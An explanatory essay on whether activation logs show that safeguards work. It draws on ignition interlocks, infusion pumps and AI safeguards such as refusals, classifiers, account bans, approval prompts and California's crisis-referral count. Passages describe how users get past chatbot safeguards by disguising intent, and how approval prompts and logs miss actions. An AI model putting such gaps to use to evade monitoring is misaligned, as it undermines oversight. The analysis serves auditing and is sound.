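# How far logs of AI safeguards can be trusted when users can bypass them

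## How safeguards engage and how they are logged

A *safeguard* is a feature meant to prevent or interrupt a harmful use of a device or an AI system, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with building a weapon. An *activation* is an instance of the safeguard engaging by blocking, refusing, warning, flagging or alerting someone, such as a chatbot showing a user the number of a crisis line. An *activation log* is the stored record of these instances. Companies cite figures from such logs as evidence that their safeguards work, and legislators have begun to require the figures. But users can often bypass a safeguard, and the log may never include what they do when they bypass it.

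A California law enacted in October 2025 requires operators of companion chatbots to report one such figure. These chatbots are AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires operators to have a protocol that includes referring users who express suicidal ideation to a suicide hotline or crisis text line. From 1 July 2027, operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many of these referral notifications they issued in the preceding calendar year, and the office must post the data on its website. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026), which licenses therapists, still described the duty in those terms in April 2026. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims advises operators that they will need records that let them count referrals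 accurately, so some companies may start logging referrals because they have to report them.

If an operator accurately reports 40,000 notifications for a year, an auditor knows how many notifications the software issued but not how many people received them, since one user may account for dozens. The total also doesn't show how many *opportunities* there were, which are occasions when the safeguard should have engaged, whether or not it did. Here, an opportunity is a conversation in which a user expresses suicidal thoughts, and some of those conversations will have passed without a notification. Without knowing the number of opportunities, the auditor cannot calculate the share that pass through the safeguard (its coverage) or, among those that do, the share in which it engages (its detection rate).

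According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have required operators to report how often they detected suicidal ideation and how often the chatbot brought the subject up, and to submit to regular audits by an independent third party. The enacted law limits the annual report to the referral count and descriptions of protocols. The dropped count of suicidal ideation would still have missed any expressions that an operator's system failed to detect.

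OpenAI has already cited a count of this kind in court. The family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued the company over his use of ChatGPT. Claims Journal (2025) reported that OpenAI responded in November 2025 that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. In the same filing, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*, the company argued that Raine repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past the warnings. If so, this was a case of *bypass*, any act by which a user avoids or gets past a safeguard. The family disputes the company's account. Fortune (2025) reported that ChatGPT sometimes offered crisis resources but often did not, and that OpenAI's own systems had identified 377 messages in the company's self-harm category.

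The 100 are directions to seek help, and the 377 are messages that a classifier put in a category. One direction may answer several messages, so comparing the two figures doesn't give a success rate. They do show that ChatGPT's safeguards engaged many times and that OpenAI's systems recorded signs of danger many times. Both sides can accept that and still disagree about whether the safeguards worked.

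### The alcohol ignition interlock

The alcohol ignition interlock, an older device, raises the same problem in a simpler form. An *interlock* is a safeguard that stops a machine from operating until someone meets a condition. This one is a breath tester wired into a car, and it keeps the engine from starting if the driver has been drinking. American courts and licensing agencies impose it mainly on people convicted of driving while impaired. About 337,000 were in use in the United States in 2016, according to the *Ignition Interlock Program Best Practices Guide* (2018) from AAMVA, the association of North American motor vehicle agencies.

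Mayer (2019), in *Ignition Interlocks*, lists four parts of an ignition interlock: a breath sensor in the passenger compartment connected to a control unit near the engine, a tamper-proof mounting for that unit, a data recorder, and a system for retests. The driver blows into the sensor, and an on-board computer calculates the breath's alcohol concentration. If the result is above a set point, or the driver gives no sample, the engine will not start, which is called a lockout.

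State law fixes the set point, the alcohol level at which the interlock stops the car from starting. It is usually 0.02 grams per decilitre, but *Interlock Data Utilization* (Taylor, Voas and colleagues, 2017), a federally funded study of nine states, found that the most widely used levels in the United States and Canada ran from 0.02 to 0.04, and that Florida locked cars only at 0.051 until July 2013. Before then, a driver whose breath measured 0.03 could have started the car in Florida but would have been locked out in a state with a set point of 0.02. Anyone comparing lockout counts between places, or in one place over time, has to know the set point.

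A start-up test cannot detect alcohol that a driver drinks on the road, or a level that keeps rising after the car pulls away. The interlock therefore requires further samples at varying intervals while the engine is running, for instance every 10 to 15 minutes. The driver gets several minutes to find a safe place to stop. A failed or missed retest does not cut the engine, because stalling in traffic is dangerous. Instead, the device logs the event and sets off an alarm, typically the horn and flashing lights, until the driver switches off the ignition or gives an acceptable sample. An activation can thus be a lockout, which keeps the car from starting, or a failed retest, which leaves a possibly drunk driver able to keep driving.

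The recorder logs the date and time of every attempt to start the car, the result of every breath test, every required and missed retest, every loss of battery power, and attempts to tamper with or circumvent the device. Taylor and colleagues write that one interlock stores approximately 2,500 breath tests in a typical year on a programme, half of them from start-ups. That is about seven tests a day, most of which are passes.

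The driver then takes the vehicle to a service centre, where the vendor (the company that supplies and maintains the device) checks the sensor's calibration and downloads the log. States decide how often this must happen. NHTSA (2013), the US road-safety agency, published model specifications for interlocks that are not binding but include a test of this process. After 30 days, the device should display a message calling for maintenance and a data download within seven days, and the car should not start if the driver ignores it. Some newer devices also transmit events as they happen.

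The vendor sends the data to whoever supervises the driver, which may be a court, a probation officer or the state's licensing agency. In Arizona, manufacturers send the licensing agency a data file with installations, removals, calibration checks and that day's violations (tampering, circumvention, missed retests and excessive breath alcohol) (Arizona Department of Transportation, 2019). Under an Iowa rule, the vendor makes a final download when a driver's interlock period ends, and issues a compliance report only if it finds no violation (Iowa Legislature, 2025). In some states the vendor also filters the data for valid violations before anyone in government sees the data.

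The *response* is what people or systems do after the device has recorded an activation. One example is a licensing agency adding months to a driver's interlock period after repeated lockouts.

Interlock data has also been used to produce a figure like the crisis-line count. Mothers Against Drunk Driving, a campaign group, collected data from 11 device companies, and on that basis AAMVA's guide credits interlocks with preventing 350,000 alcohol-impaired driving attempts in 2016 and 2.3 million since 2006. An interlock can record that an engine did not start, but counting this as a prevented drunk drive assumes that the driver then stayed off the road. The interlock would not record a trip in another car.

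### AI safeguards and the records they leave

AI developers usually apply several safeguards to the same conversation. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) describe a hypothetical developer with the safeguards they expect leading companies to use. Their list is a useful guide to what gets recorded and what does not.

The most basic safeguard is the trained refusal. During training, the developer rewards the model for declining certain requests so that it later declines similar ones. A refusal is ordinary text, and unless the developer has built in a separate marker, the software does not distinguish it from any other reply. To count refusals, someone has to label the stored conversations, either by hand or with another model. This cannot be done if the company has deleted them. The person labeling also has to decide what counts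 as a refusal, because a reply may decline half of a question and answer the rest, or answer a milder question than the user asked.

This affects California's count. If an operator has a separate program display a banner with a crisis number, each banner can write its own log entry. If the operator instead relies on the chatbot to mention the number in its reply, the referral has to be found by labelling, as refusals are. The statute refers only to a "notification", so two operators whose chatbots respond equally well to users in crisis could report very different totals.

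Classifiers leave a much clearer record. A classifier is a model whose only task is to sort text into categories such as harmful and harmless. In Clymer and colleagues' design, an input classifier checks every request, immediately rejects harmful ones and logs the incident. If a request gets through, the assistant writes a reply, and an output classifier reads the request and reply together. If the reply is harmful, the output classifier blocks it and logs the incident. Because blocking and logging happen in the same step, nobody needs to interpret the conversation afterwards to know that the classifier engaged.

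An incident log contains the requests that the classifier blocked but may omit those it examined and let through, whereas the interlock also records its passes. Like the interlock's set point, a classifier's threshold can generally be adjusted, and a developer who lowers it will log more incidents even if the users have not changed.

Some misuse shows only across a series of requests that each look harmless, so developers also monitor accounts. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer temporarily suspends an account after repeated suspicious requests, then warns the user, then bans the account. If the recorded incidents are bad enough, a human reviews them and reports the user to the authorities. The record holds the safeguard activations together with part of the response to them (the warning, the ban, the reviewer's decision). Because records are kept by account rather than by person,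 a banned user could return under a new account with an empty record, so the hypothetical developer checks users' identities.

Age-based settings change what a chatbot will do for a particular user, and often the only record is a setting on the account, with no logged event. California's law gives operators several duties toward any user the operator "knows is a minor". One is to show a default reminder, at least every three hours of continuing use, that the user should take a break and that the chatbot is not human. Those reminders are easy to log, but a count of them would mostly measure how long young users stay in conversation. The duties also apply only when the operator knows the user is a minor, so a 15-year-old whose account gives an adult's age would get no reminders, and the log would not show that any were missing.

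Parental alerts notify a parent when the system finds signs of danger in a child's conversations. The log can show that the company sent the alert, but this doesn't establish whether the parent read it or what happened at home afterwards. Alerts also work only if the child uses the account that the parent has linked.

The approval prompt is the closest of these measures to an interlock. It is used with AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks such as editing files, running programs or sending messages. Before a risky action, the agent pauses and asks a person to approve it, and the log can record the proposed action, the answer and the time. The interlock depends on a chemical measurement, but the prompt depends on a click, often by the same user who asked for the task and wants it finished. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that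 human oversight suffers from automation bias, the tendency to go along with what a machine proposes, and from the limited speed of human decisions. An "approved" entry is therefore good evidence that someone clicked, but only weak evidence that they checked the action first. If the user gives standing permission for a whole class of actions, the agent stops prompting for those actions and the log no longer receives entries from the prompts.

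It can be hard for people outside a company to know which of these records a published figure comes from. Bengio and colleagues found that developers vary widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards and monitoring. A company that says it "stopped" a million harmful requests might be counting classifier blocks, refusals that another model labelled later, or both.

### Why the interlock is a useful precedent

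The interlock is valuable partly because it is much simpler than a chatbot. It has continuously recorded tests, including passes, for decades, so researchers could do more than count lockouts. Taylor and colleagues describe an analysis of 38 million breath tests by roughly 20,000 drivers in Alberta, Quebec and Texas. Positive tests on weekdays peaked at 8 a.m. in all three places, probably because of drinking the night before. The share of a driver's tests that were positive also helped predict whether that driver would offend again after the interlock was removed. Calculating that share requires the total number of tests, which a list of lockouts doesn't include.

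Interlock users also have a strong motive to defeat the device, because most did not choose it and it can stop them from driving their own car. Mayer reports that drivers often try to circumvent the interlock in the first few weeks after installation, and that they try less as they learn that the device records their attempts. A user who wants an answer that a chatbot will not give has a similar motive, which accounts for much of what makes a log hard to trust. Public bodies outside the companies that make interlocks have also examined their records. NHTSA sponsored the nine-state study, which covered about two thirds of all interlocks in the country, and public auditors have examined interlock logs.

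The interlock has several advantages over AI safeguards. Its sensor measures a physical quantity, and a technician can check it against a known sample, whereas a classifier has to infer what a person means. The driver is a named individual under a legal order, while a chatbot user may be anonymous and may be using other chatbots as well. An interlock built to the federal specifications will immobilise the car when the log is overdue for download. AI companies keep their logs on their own servers, and outsiders see only what the companies choose to publish or what a law or court requires them to hand over.

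## What a count of activations can and cannot show

Someone who cites a large number of activations as proof that a safeguard works relies on five premises, usually without stating them:

1. Dangerous uses pass through the safeguard.
2. The safeguard detects them.
3. The log records each detection correctly.
4. The record survives and reaches the people who rely on it.
5. The activation changes what happens next.

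A count of lockouts from an alcohol interlock shows how well the device protects people only if those who want to drive drunk try to do so in the car that has it, the sensor detects the alcohol, the recorder logs a lockout, the vendor downloads the entry and passes it on, and the driver then stays off the road. If any of these steps fails often enough, a log can hold thousands of activations while the safeguard protects few people.

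The first four premises can be written as a formula:

L = N × c × s × r + F

L is the number of activations in the log, N is the number of opportunities, c is the coverage and s is the detection rate. The term r is the share of genuine activations that appear in the log the auditor receives, so it combines the third and fourth premises. F is the number of *false alarms* in the log, which are activations when there was no opportunity, such as a lockout caused by mouthwash.

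The fifth premise has no letter, because the formula counts log entries and not what happens after them.

Suppose two interlock programmes, A and B, each log 400 lockouts in a year, with no false alarms. In Programme A, drivers make 500 attempts to drive drunk, all of them in cars with interlocks. The devices detect 80% of the attempts and record every lockout, so the log holds 500 × 1 × 0.8 × 1 = 400 entries. The other 100 drunk trips go ahead.

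In Programme B, drivers make 4,000 attempts to drive drunk, but only a quarter of them (1,000) are in cars with interlocks. The interlocks detect half of those and lock the driver out 500 times, and 80% of the lockouts reach the log, which gives 400 entries. The safeguard therefore engages in 12.5% of attempts, and the other 3,500 drunk trips go ahead. Programme B lets through 35 times as many drunk trips as Programme A, although both logs contain 400 entries.

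Rearranging the formula gives c × s, the share of opportunities in which the safeguard engages, as (L − F) ÷ (N × r). To tell A and B apart, an auditor therefore needs the number of opportunities, the number of false alarms and the share recorded. Knowing c and s separately helps in deciding what to fix. A perfect sensor would double Programme B's logged lockouts to 800, which would look like a great improvement, but the programme would still stop only a quarter of the attempts.

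If there are no false alarms, the count of 400 shows that drivers made at least 400 attempts and the interlocks blocked at least 400. If the number of false alarms is unknown, the log doesn't establish a minimum for either.

### The 350,000 prevented drunk drives

Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD) published its figure of 350,000 in *2.3 Million Attempts To Drive Drunk Stopped By Ignition Interlocks* (2017). The exact count is 348,727 starts blocked between 1 December 2015 and 1 December 2016, each with a breath alcohol level of at least 0.08. MADD wrote that it collected data from 11 manufacturers, but its source note names ten. In the press release, *State-by-State Statistics Show Nearly 350,000 Stops in 2016* (2017), MADD's president said the count showed how many times people already caught driving drunk "would be out on the road again" without the devices.

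In the formula, L is 348,727. MADD's report doesn't count devices, tests or drivers, but other sources allow a rough comparison. AAMVA reports roughly 337,000 interlocks for 2016, which works out to about one blocked start per device per year. The figures from Taylor and colleagues imply about 1,250 start-up tests per device per year. At that rate, the interlocks blocked about one start-up attempt in 1,200 for a reading of 0.08 or more.

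That rate still isn't a success rate, because most of the other 1,199 attempts presumably came from sober drivers. It also leaves out every trip in a car without an interlock. *Enhancing the Use of Vehicle Alcohol Interlocks With Emerging Technology* (Voas, 2014) cites a New Mexico sample in which police rearrested 1.9% of interlock users for driving drunk in a car without the device. They made up 76% of all the interlock users rearrested. These arrests show that coverage was below 1, but the 76% doesn't measure coverage, because a working interlock stops a drunk trip before police can make an arrest, so arrests will over-represent cars without one.

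The total also depends on whether repeated attempts are counted separately. A driver who is locked out at 11 p.m. and again at 11.10 and 11.20 has produced three blocked starts in one evening. MADD doesn't say whether the manufacturers merged such repeats. If the average was two blocked starts per evening, 350,000 "attempts" would come from 175,000 evenings.

The count of blocked starts depends on the alcohol level used as the cutoff. MADD's *Ignition Interlock Report* (2026) gives 336,883 blocked starts in 2025 at 0.08 or above, and 2,656,155, nearly eight times as many, from the same devices at 0.02 or above. MADD's headline uses the smaller number, which is more careful because a driver at 0.03 is below the legal limit in every state, and calling that blocked start a prevented drunk drive would be an exaggeration.

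To support a claim about safety, the count of 350,000 lockouts would have to be accompanied by the number of devices and tests, a rule for counting repeat attempts, an estimate of false alarms, and some evidence of what drivers did after a lockout. It would also need a comparison with similar offenders who had no interlock. Researchers have made that comparison for interlocks in general, and Voas cites two meta-analyses in which reoffending was about 64% lower while the device was on the car. This comparison doesn't depend on the count of lockouts, and it is much better evidence that interlocks work.

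When MADD announced its figures for 2018, it also called the more than 3 million starts blocked to date "a big reason" for a fall in road deaths. MADD's *In-Car Breathalyzers Prevented 5.7 Million Drunk Driving Attempts Since 2006* (2026) reported that drunk-driving deaths rose 17% from 2019 to 2024. MADD's count of blocked starts rose by about 5% between those two years. Neither change in deaths is good evidence of whether the lockouts save lives, because interlock users are a small part of the driving population and national deaths depend mostly on everyone else. Anyone who counted the earlier fall in the lockouts' favor would also have to count the later rise against them.

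### Counting users instead of activations

In *Ignition Interlock Monthly Data Reports*, Fulkerson (2009) instead measured the share of people with at least one event of a given kind. The data were an Arkansas interlock provider's monthly reports on 1,945 people whom district courts had convicted of driving while intoxicated between 1995 and 1999. The interlock had at least once prevented 44.6% of them (about 870 people) from driving while legally intoxicated. A third had at least one retest violation, and nearly 12% had used a by-pass switch to start the car at least once.

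Counting people is better than counting lockouts because one persistent drinker cannot inflate the figure, and the number of users provides a denominator. However, the formula calls for the number of opportunities as the denominator. The 55.4% of users whom the device never blocked could include people who stopped driving after drinking, people who drove another car and people who got past the test. Fulkerson could not tell whether the by-pass events were attempts to drive drunk or responses to a faulty device.

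An "at least once" figure also grows with time. Suppose a driver takes 1,250 start-up tests in a year and never drinks. If the device wrongly blocks one start-up in every 2,100, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one lockout in the year is about 45%. A very small error rate could therefore produce a result like the one in Arkansas, though this doesn't mean that false alarms did produce it. Fulkerson described the number of false positives as problematic.

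Fulkerson concluded that the interlock is effective at preventing drunk driving in a car that has one. The 44.6% figure supports the narrower claim that many convicted drivers kept trying to drive after drinking and the device sometimes stopped them. A claim about safety would need the rate of lockouts per test or per month, a second breath test to confirm each lockout, some record of the users' other driving, and a comparison of their rearrests with those of similar offenders.

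### An AI developer's count

OpenAI's count in the Raine case, "more than 100" directions to seek help, provides less information than either of these. It is only a lower bound on L for one user.

The count doesn't establish how many of his messages called for such a direction (N). The 377 flagged messages don't settle this, since a classifier can miss some messages and wrongly flag others. Coverage may have been nearly complete for what he wrote to ChatGPT, but the count has no bearing on conversations elsewhere. OpenAI argues that he disguised his intentions. If he did, the safeguards probably engaged less often than they would have for plainly worded messages, so the argument that shifts responsibility to the user also implies that the safeguards missed opportunities to engage.

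The last two terms, r and F, depend on how OpenAI found the directions in ordinary text and on whether it included any that answered harmless messages. The two sides disagree about the fifth premise, that the activations changed what happened.

California's annual referral count will disclose the same single term for a whole service.

### Why a rise or a fall is ambiguous

A drop in activations from one year to the next doesn't by itself show that people are behaving better, because a change in any term of the formula can produce the same drop. Here are four ways Programme A's log could fall from 400 entries to 200, all without false alarms.

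| What changed | N | c | s | r | Logged lockouts | Drunk trips that went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 500 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 400 | 100 |
| Drivers try half as often | 250 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 200 | 50 |
| Half the attempts move to other cars | 500 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 | 200 | 300 |
| A changed threshold halves detection | 500 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 200 | 300 |
| The recorder loses half its entries | 500 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 200 | 100 |

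Drunk trips have halved in one row, tripled in two and stayed the same in the last.

Logs from real alcohol interlocks show large falls in lockouts and positive breath tests. *Mandating Treatment Based on Interlock Performance* (Voas, Tippetts and colleagues) cites a study of 7,433 offenders in which 54% had lockouts during their first three months on the device and 22% during the last three months of a two-year term. *Behavioral monitoring of DUI offenders with the Alcohol Ignition Interlock Recorder* (Marques, Voas and colleagues, 1999) followed 1,309 offenders in Alberta through about 3 million breath tests and found that the share of positive tests halved between the start and the end of the interlock period.

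The good explanation is that drivers learned not to drive after drinking, which is what the interlock is for. Most of the Alberta drivers drove as much at the end as at the beginning, and later biomarker evidence suggests that interlock users keep drinking about as much as before. Both findings fit that explanation, but they would also fit if drivers had learned to take another car on the nights they drank. Among those who had the device for a year or more, driving in the interlock car fell by about 20%, and Marques and colleagues wrote that they could not tell whether these people had changed their habits or switched vehicles.

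The count can also fall because the device or the rules around it change. The sensor can change as well as the set point. According to AAMVA, the federal specifications of 2013 called for alcohol-specific technology that has reduced false positives, so lockouts could decline as new devices replaced old ones even if drivers did nothing differently. When Florida began requiring treatment for people with repeated violations, it also lowered the blood alcohol level at arrest that required first offenders to install an interlock, from above 0.20 to above 0.15. This brought in a different group of first offenders. Voas and colleagues therefore left first offenders out of their study, but someone with only a state total can't do this.

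The rate of activations can also vary with the season. In Alberta, warnings and failures made up 0.55% of tests in June and 0.32% in January, so a company that compared those two months could report a drop of about 40% without having changed anything.

New Hampshire's figures show what a problem in the data might look like, though it is visible only because MADD splits blocked starts by alcohol level. MADD's tables give the state 1,173 blocked starts at 0.08 or above in 2023, 5,048 in 2024 and 1,006 in 2025. A sudden wave of drunk driving should have raised the lower readings too, but MADD's *Drunk Driving Attempts Stopped by an Ignition Interlock in 2024* (2026) lists 7,531 New Hampshire starts blocked below 0.08 in 2024, not much more than the 6,776 in 2025. Readings of 0.08 or above made up 40% of the state's blocked starts in 2024, compared with 13% in 2025 and 13% nationally in both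 years. MADD doesn't explain the jump. A faulty batch of devices or an error in one company's submission seems more likely than a fourfold rise in attempts to drive very drunk with little change in attempts to drive slightly drunk.

The national total, which fell 17% from 404,930 in 2023 to 336,883 in 2025, is harder to interpret. Drivers may have made fewer attempts, courts may have ordered fewer interlocks, or more drivers may have used other cars. The table doesn't include the number of devices in use, which would help to distinguish between these explanations.

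A rise in the count can also have several causes. New Jersey's count went from 15,759 in 2019 to 39,775 in 2023. The increase could come from more interlocks on the road, which would probably be good news, or from more drinking among the same drivers. Likewise, if a chatbot company's crisis referrals double, it may have twice as many users, a more sensitive classifier, or users in more distress.

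### When counts do carry information

The records are still useful. If the population, the threshold and the recording stay the same, differences in the log are much more likely to reflect differences in what people do. Interlock programmes come fairly close to this for individual drivers, because each driver uses the same device under the same rules for months and the log includes passes as well as failures.

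Recording passed tests as well as failed ones makes it possible to calculate failure rates. In the Alberta data, the most failed tests occurred between 7 and 8 a.m., but the failure rate was highest at around 2 a.m. The morning count is high mainly because that is when most people start their cars. Someone with only a list of failures would have wrongly concluded that interlock users are most likely to be drunk at the wheel between 7 and 8 a.m.

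The best evidence that the logs carry information is that they predict reoffending after the interlock is removed. The share of all tests that are positive predicts it, and Taylor and colleagues list two other predictors: the number of lockouts and the share of tests between 7 and 9 a.m. that are positive. Marques and colleagues calculated that a person who stopped drinking just before midnight with a blood alcohol level of 0.17, the average for arrested drunk drivers, would still fail a test six or seven hours later. However, mouthwash or a morning drink can also cause a positive result.

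Marques, Tippetts and colleagues (2001), in *Predicting repeat DUI offenses with the alcohol interlock recorder*, used more than 5.5 million breath tests from Alberta to predict which drivers would reoffend. They tracked reoffending for up to two years after the interlocks were removed. The best predictors were the number of earlier drunk-driving offences and the number of warnings (readings of 0.02 to 0.04) and failures (above 0.04) in the first five months. Together these identified more than 60% of repeat offences, with a false positive rate below 10%.

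How useful a rule for predicting reoffending is depends on how common reoffending is. Suppose 100 of 1,000 drivers go on to reoffend. A rule that flags 60% of reoffenders and 10% of everyone else would correctly flag 60 drivers and wrongly flag 90, so most of the people it flagged would not reoffend. That is good enough for deciding whom to monitor more closely or offer treatment, but it is a weak basis for punishing anyone.

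Counts can also help compare groups under the same conditions. In the 1999 study, offenders in Calgary received counselling at their service visits and offenders in Edmonton did not. Both cities used the same provider and the same provincial thresholds. The Calgary drivers recorded fewer failures, even after the researchers adjusted for prior offences, drinking and other differences. The researchers tentatively attributed this to the counselling. However, the study compared only two cities, and the counselling included advice on avoiding warnings and failures, so it could have reduced recorded failures without improving the driving as much.

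The drivers whom the interlock stopped most often are also the most likely to drive drunk once it is gone, so a high count for one person is a warning about that person. This predictive evidence does not support the usual way of citing activation counts. By the same reasoning, a user's hundredth crisis referral from a chatbot would be a sign that the earlier ones may not have been enough, and a reason for a person to look at the conversation.

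Developers would have to test whether crisis referrals or blocked requests predict harm the way lockouts do, and the interlock studies show what that test requires. A developer would have to keep the classifier and its threshold fixed, or rerun one version over old conversations. It would also have to follow the same people over time and have a record of what happened to them afterwards. The Alberta researchers could match each interlock to a named driver's official record of offences, but a chatbot company has no comparable record for its users.

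## Bypass and the traces it leaves in the log

How badly bypass misleads an auditor depends on the trace it leaves in the log. Suppose four people with interlock orders have each drunk too much, and all four drive home:

- Ana borrows her sister's car, which has no interlock. Her own device records nothing that evening.
- Ben asks a sober friend to blow into the sensor. The log records a pass at 0.00.
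- Carl's device loses power for 40 minutes. The log records the gap, which could come from tampering or from a flat battery.
- Dana interferes with the device in a way that it can recognise, and the log records tampering.

An auditor who counts lockouts finds none for any of the four. An auditor who reads the full log would find Dana's entry and might ask about Carl's, but would have no reason to ask about Ana or Ben.

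Bypass can thus leave no record, a false pass (a normal pass logged when the safeguard should have engaged), an anomaly that someone could notice, or a correct record of tampering. In the formula, trips like Ana's, which leave no record, lower the coverage, and trips like Ben's, which leave a false pass, lower the detection rate. These two outcomes damage an audit most because the log shows no sign of a problem. The false pass is arguably worse, since it counts as a sober test and improves Ben's record. If a log keeps only activations, as some AI incident logs do, Ben's trip leaves no entry either.

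### Drivers who never install the device

*Ignition Interlock Device Compliance and Monitoring* (2026), an audit by the staff of Washington State's Joint Legislative Audit and Review Committee (JLARC), measured how many drivers required to install an interlock had done so. Licensing records for 65,782 such drivers, convicted between January 2018 and June 2025, showed that 27% had completed the requirement and 14% had a device installed at the time. The other 59% had not installed one, so interlock logs contain no data on their driving.

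The auditors matched driving records to wage records for about 8,000 people convicted between August 2023 and November 2024 to see who installs the interlock. The installation rate was 30% among the lowest earners and 74% among those earning $100,000 or more. Half of the group earned less than $28,000 a year, and an interlock costs about $2,700 a year. Income remained the strongest predictor of installation after controlling for the length of the requirement and the travel time to a service centre. The wage records leave out people who were unemployed, self-employed or working in another state, so the matched group may have been better off than interlock drivers in general.

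The lockout log therefore over-represents drivers who can afford the device. The log can also make a successful policy look like a failure. If cheaper devices raised the installation rate from 41% to 60%, and the new users tried to drive drunk as often as the existing ones, logged lockouts would rise by almost half without anyone drinking more.

Not all of the 59% is bypass, because Washington lets these drivers choose between installing an interlock and not driving. No agency tracks how many choose not to drive. Some have no car, and others have a licence suspended for another reason. JLARC also lists the perceived risk of getting caught as a likely influence, because police typically discover a missing interlock only after stopping the car for something else.

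The Washington State Patrol's *Ignition Interlock Device Compliance Report* (2025) gives a much lower compliance rate of 23.6%. The patrol, which regulates the state's interlock industry, counted about 21,000 drivers taking part at any given time and 68,000 who were not complying. Differences in who is in the denominator probably explain much of the gap between 41% and 23.6%. The requirement doesn't expire, so people who never install a device stay in the patrol's count indefinitely, while those who complete the requirement leave it. If the legislative auditors had left out the 27% who had finished, their figure would have been 14 out of 73, or 19%.

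The patrol describes its 23.6% as the rate among people who are still driving, but 23.6% is 21,000 out of 89,000, so the calculation seems to treat all 68,000 as drivers. The patrol's own fieldwork suggests that many of them were not driving. Between April and June 2025, troopers in Snohomish County looked for people who had an interlock restriction but no device. From a list of 2,039 people, they tried 584 homes and spoke to 234 people, and another 48 called back after finding a notice on the door. Of those contacted, 89% said they knew about the restriction and were not driving, for financial, medical or lifestyle reasons. Eighteen later sought an interlock.

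People have a reason to tell a trooper they don't drive, since driving without the required interlock is a crime. The troopers also reached only a small part of the list. Even so, the answers help limit the estimate of coverage. If all of the 59% without an interlock drive, the interlock covers 41% of the drivers it is meant for. If 89% of them don't drive, as they said, only 6 or 7 in every 100 people with an order are driving without a device, and the interlock covers about 86% of those who drive. An auditor could defend any figure between 41% and 86%, and the interlock logs would not help narrow the range. The calculation also counts people rather than trips, so it misses drivers like Ana, who has an interlock and takes another car.

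Even the 41% figure depends on records that nobody fully checks. Manufacturers must report each installation and removal to the state's Department of Licensing within 48 hours, but the auditors found that the department doesn't enforce the deadline and checks only a monthly sample of the data, for billing accuracy.

### Infusion pumps used without their dose limits

Unlike a driver, who has to find another car to avoid the interlock, a nurse can avoid the dose limits on an infusion pump while using the same pump. These pumps deliver drugs into a vein at a set rate, and "smart" pumps also contain a drug library, a list of drugs with dose limits the hospital has chosen. If the nurse selects the drug from the library, the pump checks the dose against the limits and warns of a likely overdose. If the nurse programs a basic infusion instead, the pump has no limits to check and gives no dose warning.

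How often nurses bypass the safety software on infusion pumps varies widely. *Making drug delivery in the ICU safer* (Dimech, Le Page and colleagues, 2012) puts the UK average for use of the software at 50%. At that rate, if errors are equally common with and without the software, the pumps can warn of at most half of the overdoses that nurses program.

*The frequency of intravenous medication administration errors related to smart infusion pumps* (Schnock, Dykes and Albert, 2017) reports observations of nurses at work in ten US hospitals. About 60% of infusions involved at least one error, although patients rarely came to harm. The share of infusions given without the smart pump or outside its drug library ranged from 0% in one hospital to 38% in another. A count of overdose warnings from the second hospital would leave out more than a third of its infusions, and a reader could not tell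 this from the count.

The problem persists even where staff mostly use the library. In *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care*, a study of newborns on continuous medication, nurses ran 11–16% of infusions as basic infusions. The researchers asked staff why and learned that the library lacked many of the intravenous fluids the unit used, so the hospital began adding them. *Intravenous smart pump drug library compliance*, which covers 44 hospitals over a year, similarly reports that compliance was higher where the library had more profiles.

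How much an auditor can learn about bypass depends on which records the hospital provides. *Twelve-Month Review of Infusion Pump Near-Miss Medication and Dose Selection Errors* used the error logs of 2,044 pumps at a large hospital in Riyadh. Those logs record every attempt to program a dose outside the hospital's range, along with the time and how the user responded to the alert. But a basic infusion is programmed without the library, so it has no range and triggers no such alert. The 44-hospital study used the hospitals' electronic data to calculate how often nurses used the library. An auditor needs both kinds of data. If nurses grew tired of the alerts and stopped selecting the library, the error log would show fewer dangerous doses, and only the compliance data would show why.

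Comparable compliance data are rarely available for AI safeguards, because people usually avoid the safeguards by going somewhere else. If one chatbot refuses a request, the user can ask another company's chatbot or run a model on a home computer. In the first company's log, a refusal followed by no further messages looks the same whether the user gave up or got the answer elsewhere.

### False passes

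Police in Washington knew that some drivers were getting other people to take their breath tests. "We've had cases where impaired drivers asked passengers, friends or even children," a State Patrol lieutenant said in Kent Reporter's *State’s alcohol ignition interlocks to include cameras*. The interlock measures the alcohol in a breath sample but cannot identify who gave it, so the log records these tests as normal passes. Retests make this harder because the helper has to stay in the car, but a sober passenger can take those as well.

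False passes can also get the device removed sooner. Washington drivers must go without a violation for the last 180 days of their restriction, and a failed test restarts the 180 days. A driver who always has a sober helper take the test would appear to have met the condition.

The state responded by requiring a camera from 1 January 2013. It takes a picture each time someone uses the interlock, so if another person takes the test, the record shows a normal reading with the wrong face. The pictures can also clear a driver. According to the Washington State Patrol's *Ignition Interlock* page, a missed retest doesn't count as a violation if the image confirms that the driver was not there, and a failed retest doesn't count if the driver passes another within 10 minutes and the camera verifies it.

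The camera helps only if someone compares the pictures with the driver. Taylor and colleagues found that a typical device records 2,500 breath tests a year. At that rate, Washington's 21,000 active drivers would produce more than 50 million pictures a year. That is too many to check by hand, so a picture of the wrong person may go unnoticed. A picture also shows only who gave the sample, and two people can change seats afterwards.

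Hospitals have a close equivalent in the barcode checks that nurses use when giving medication. The nurse scans the drug and then the patient's wristband, and the system gives an alert if the two don't match the doctor's order. Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, studied these checks at five American hospitals between 2003 and 2006. They watched and shadowed nurses, interviewed staff, sat in on meetings, took part in one hospital's formal analysis of how the process could fail, and examined a month of logs from four of the hospitals.

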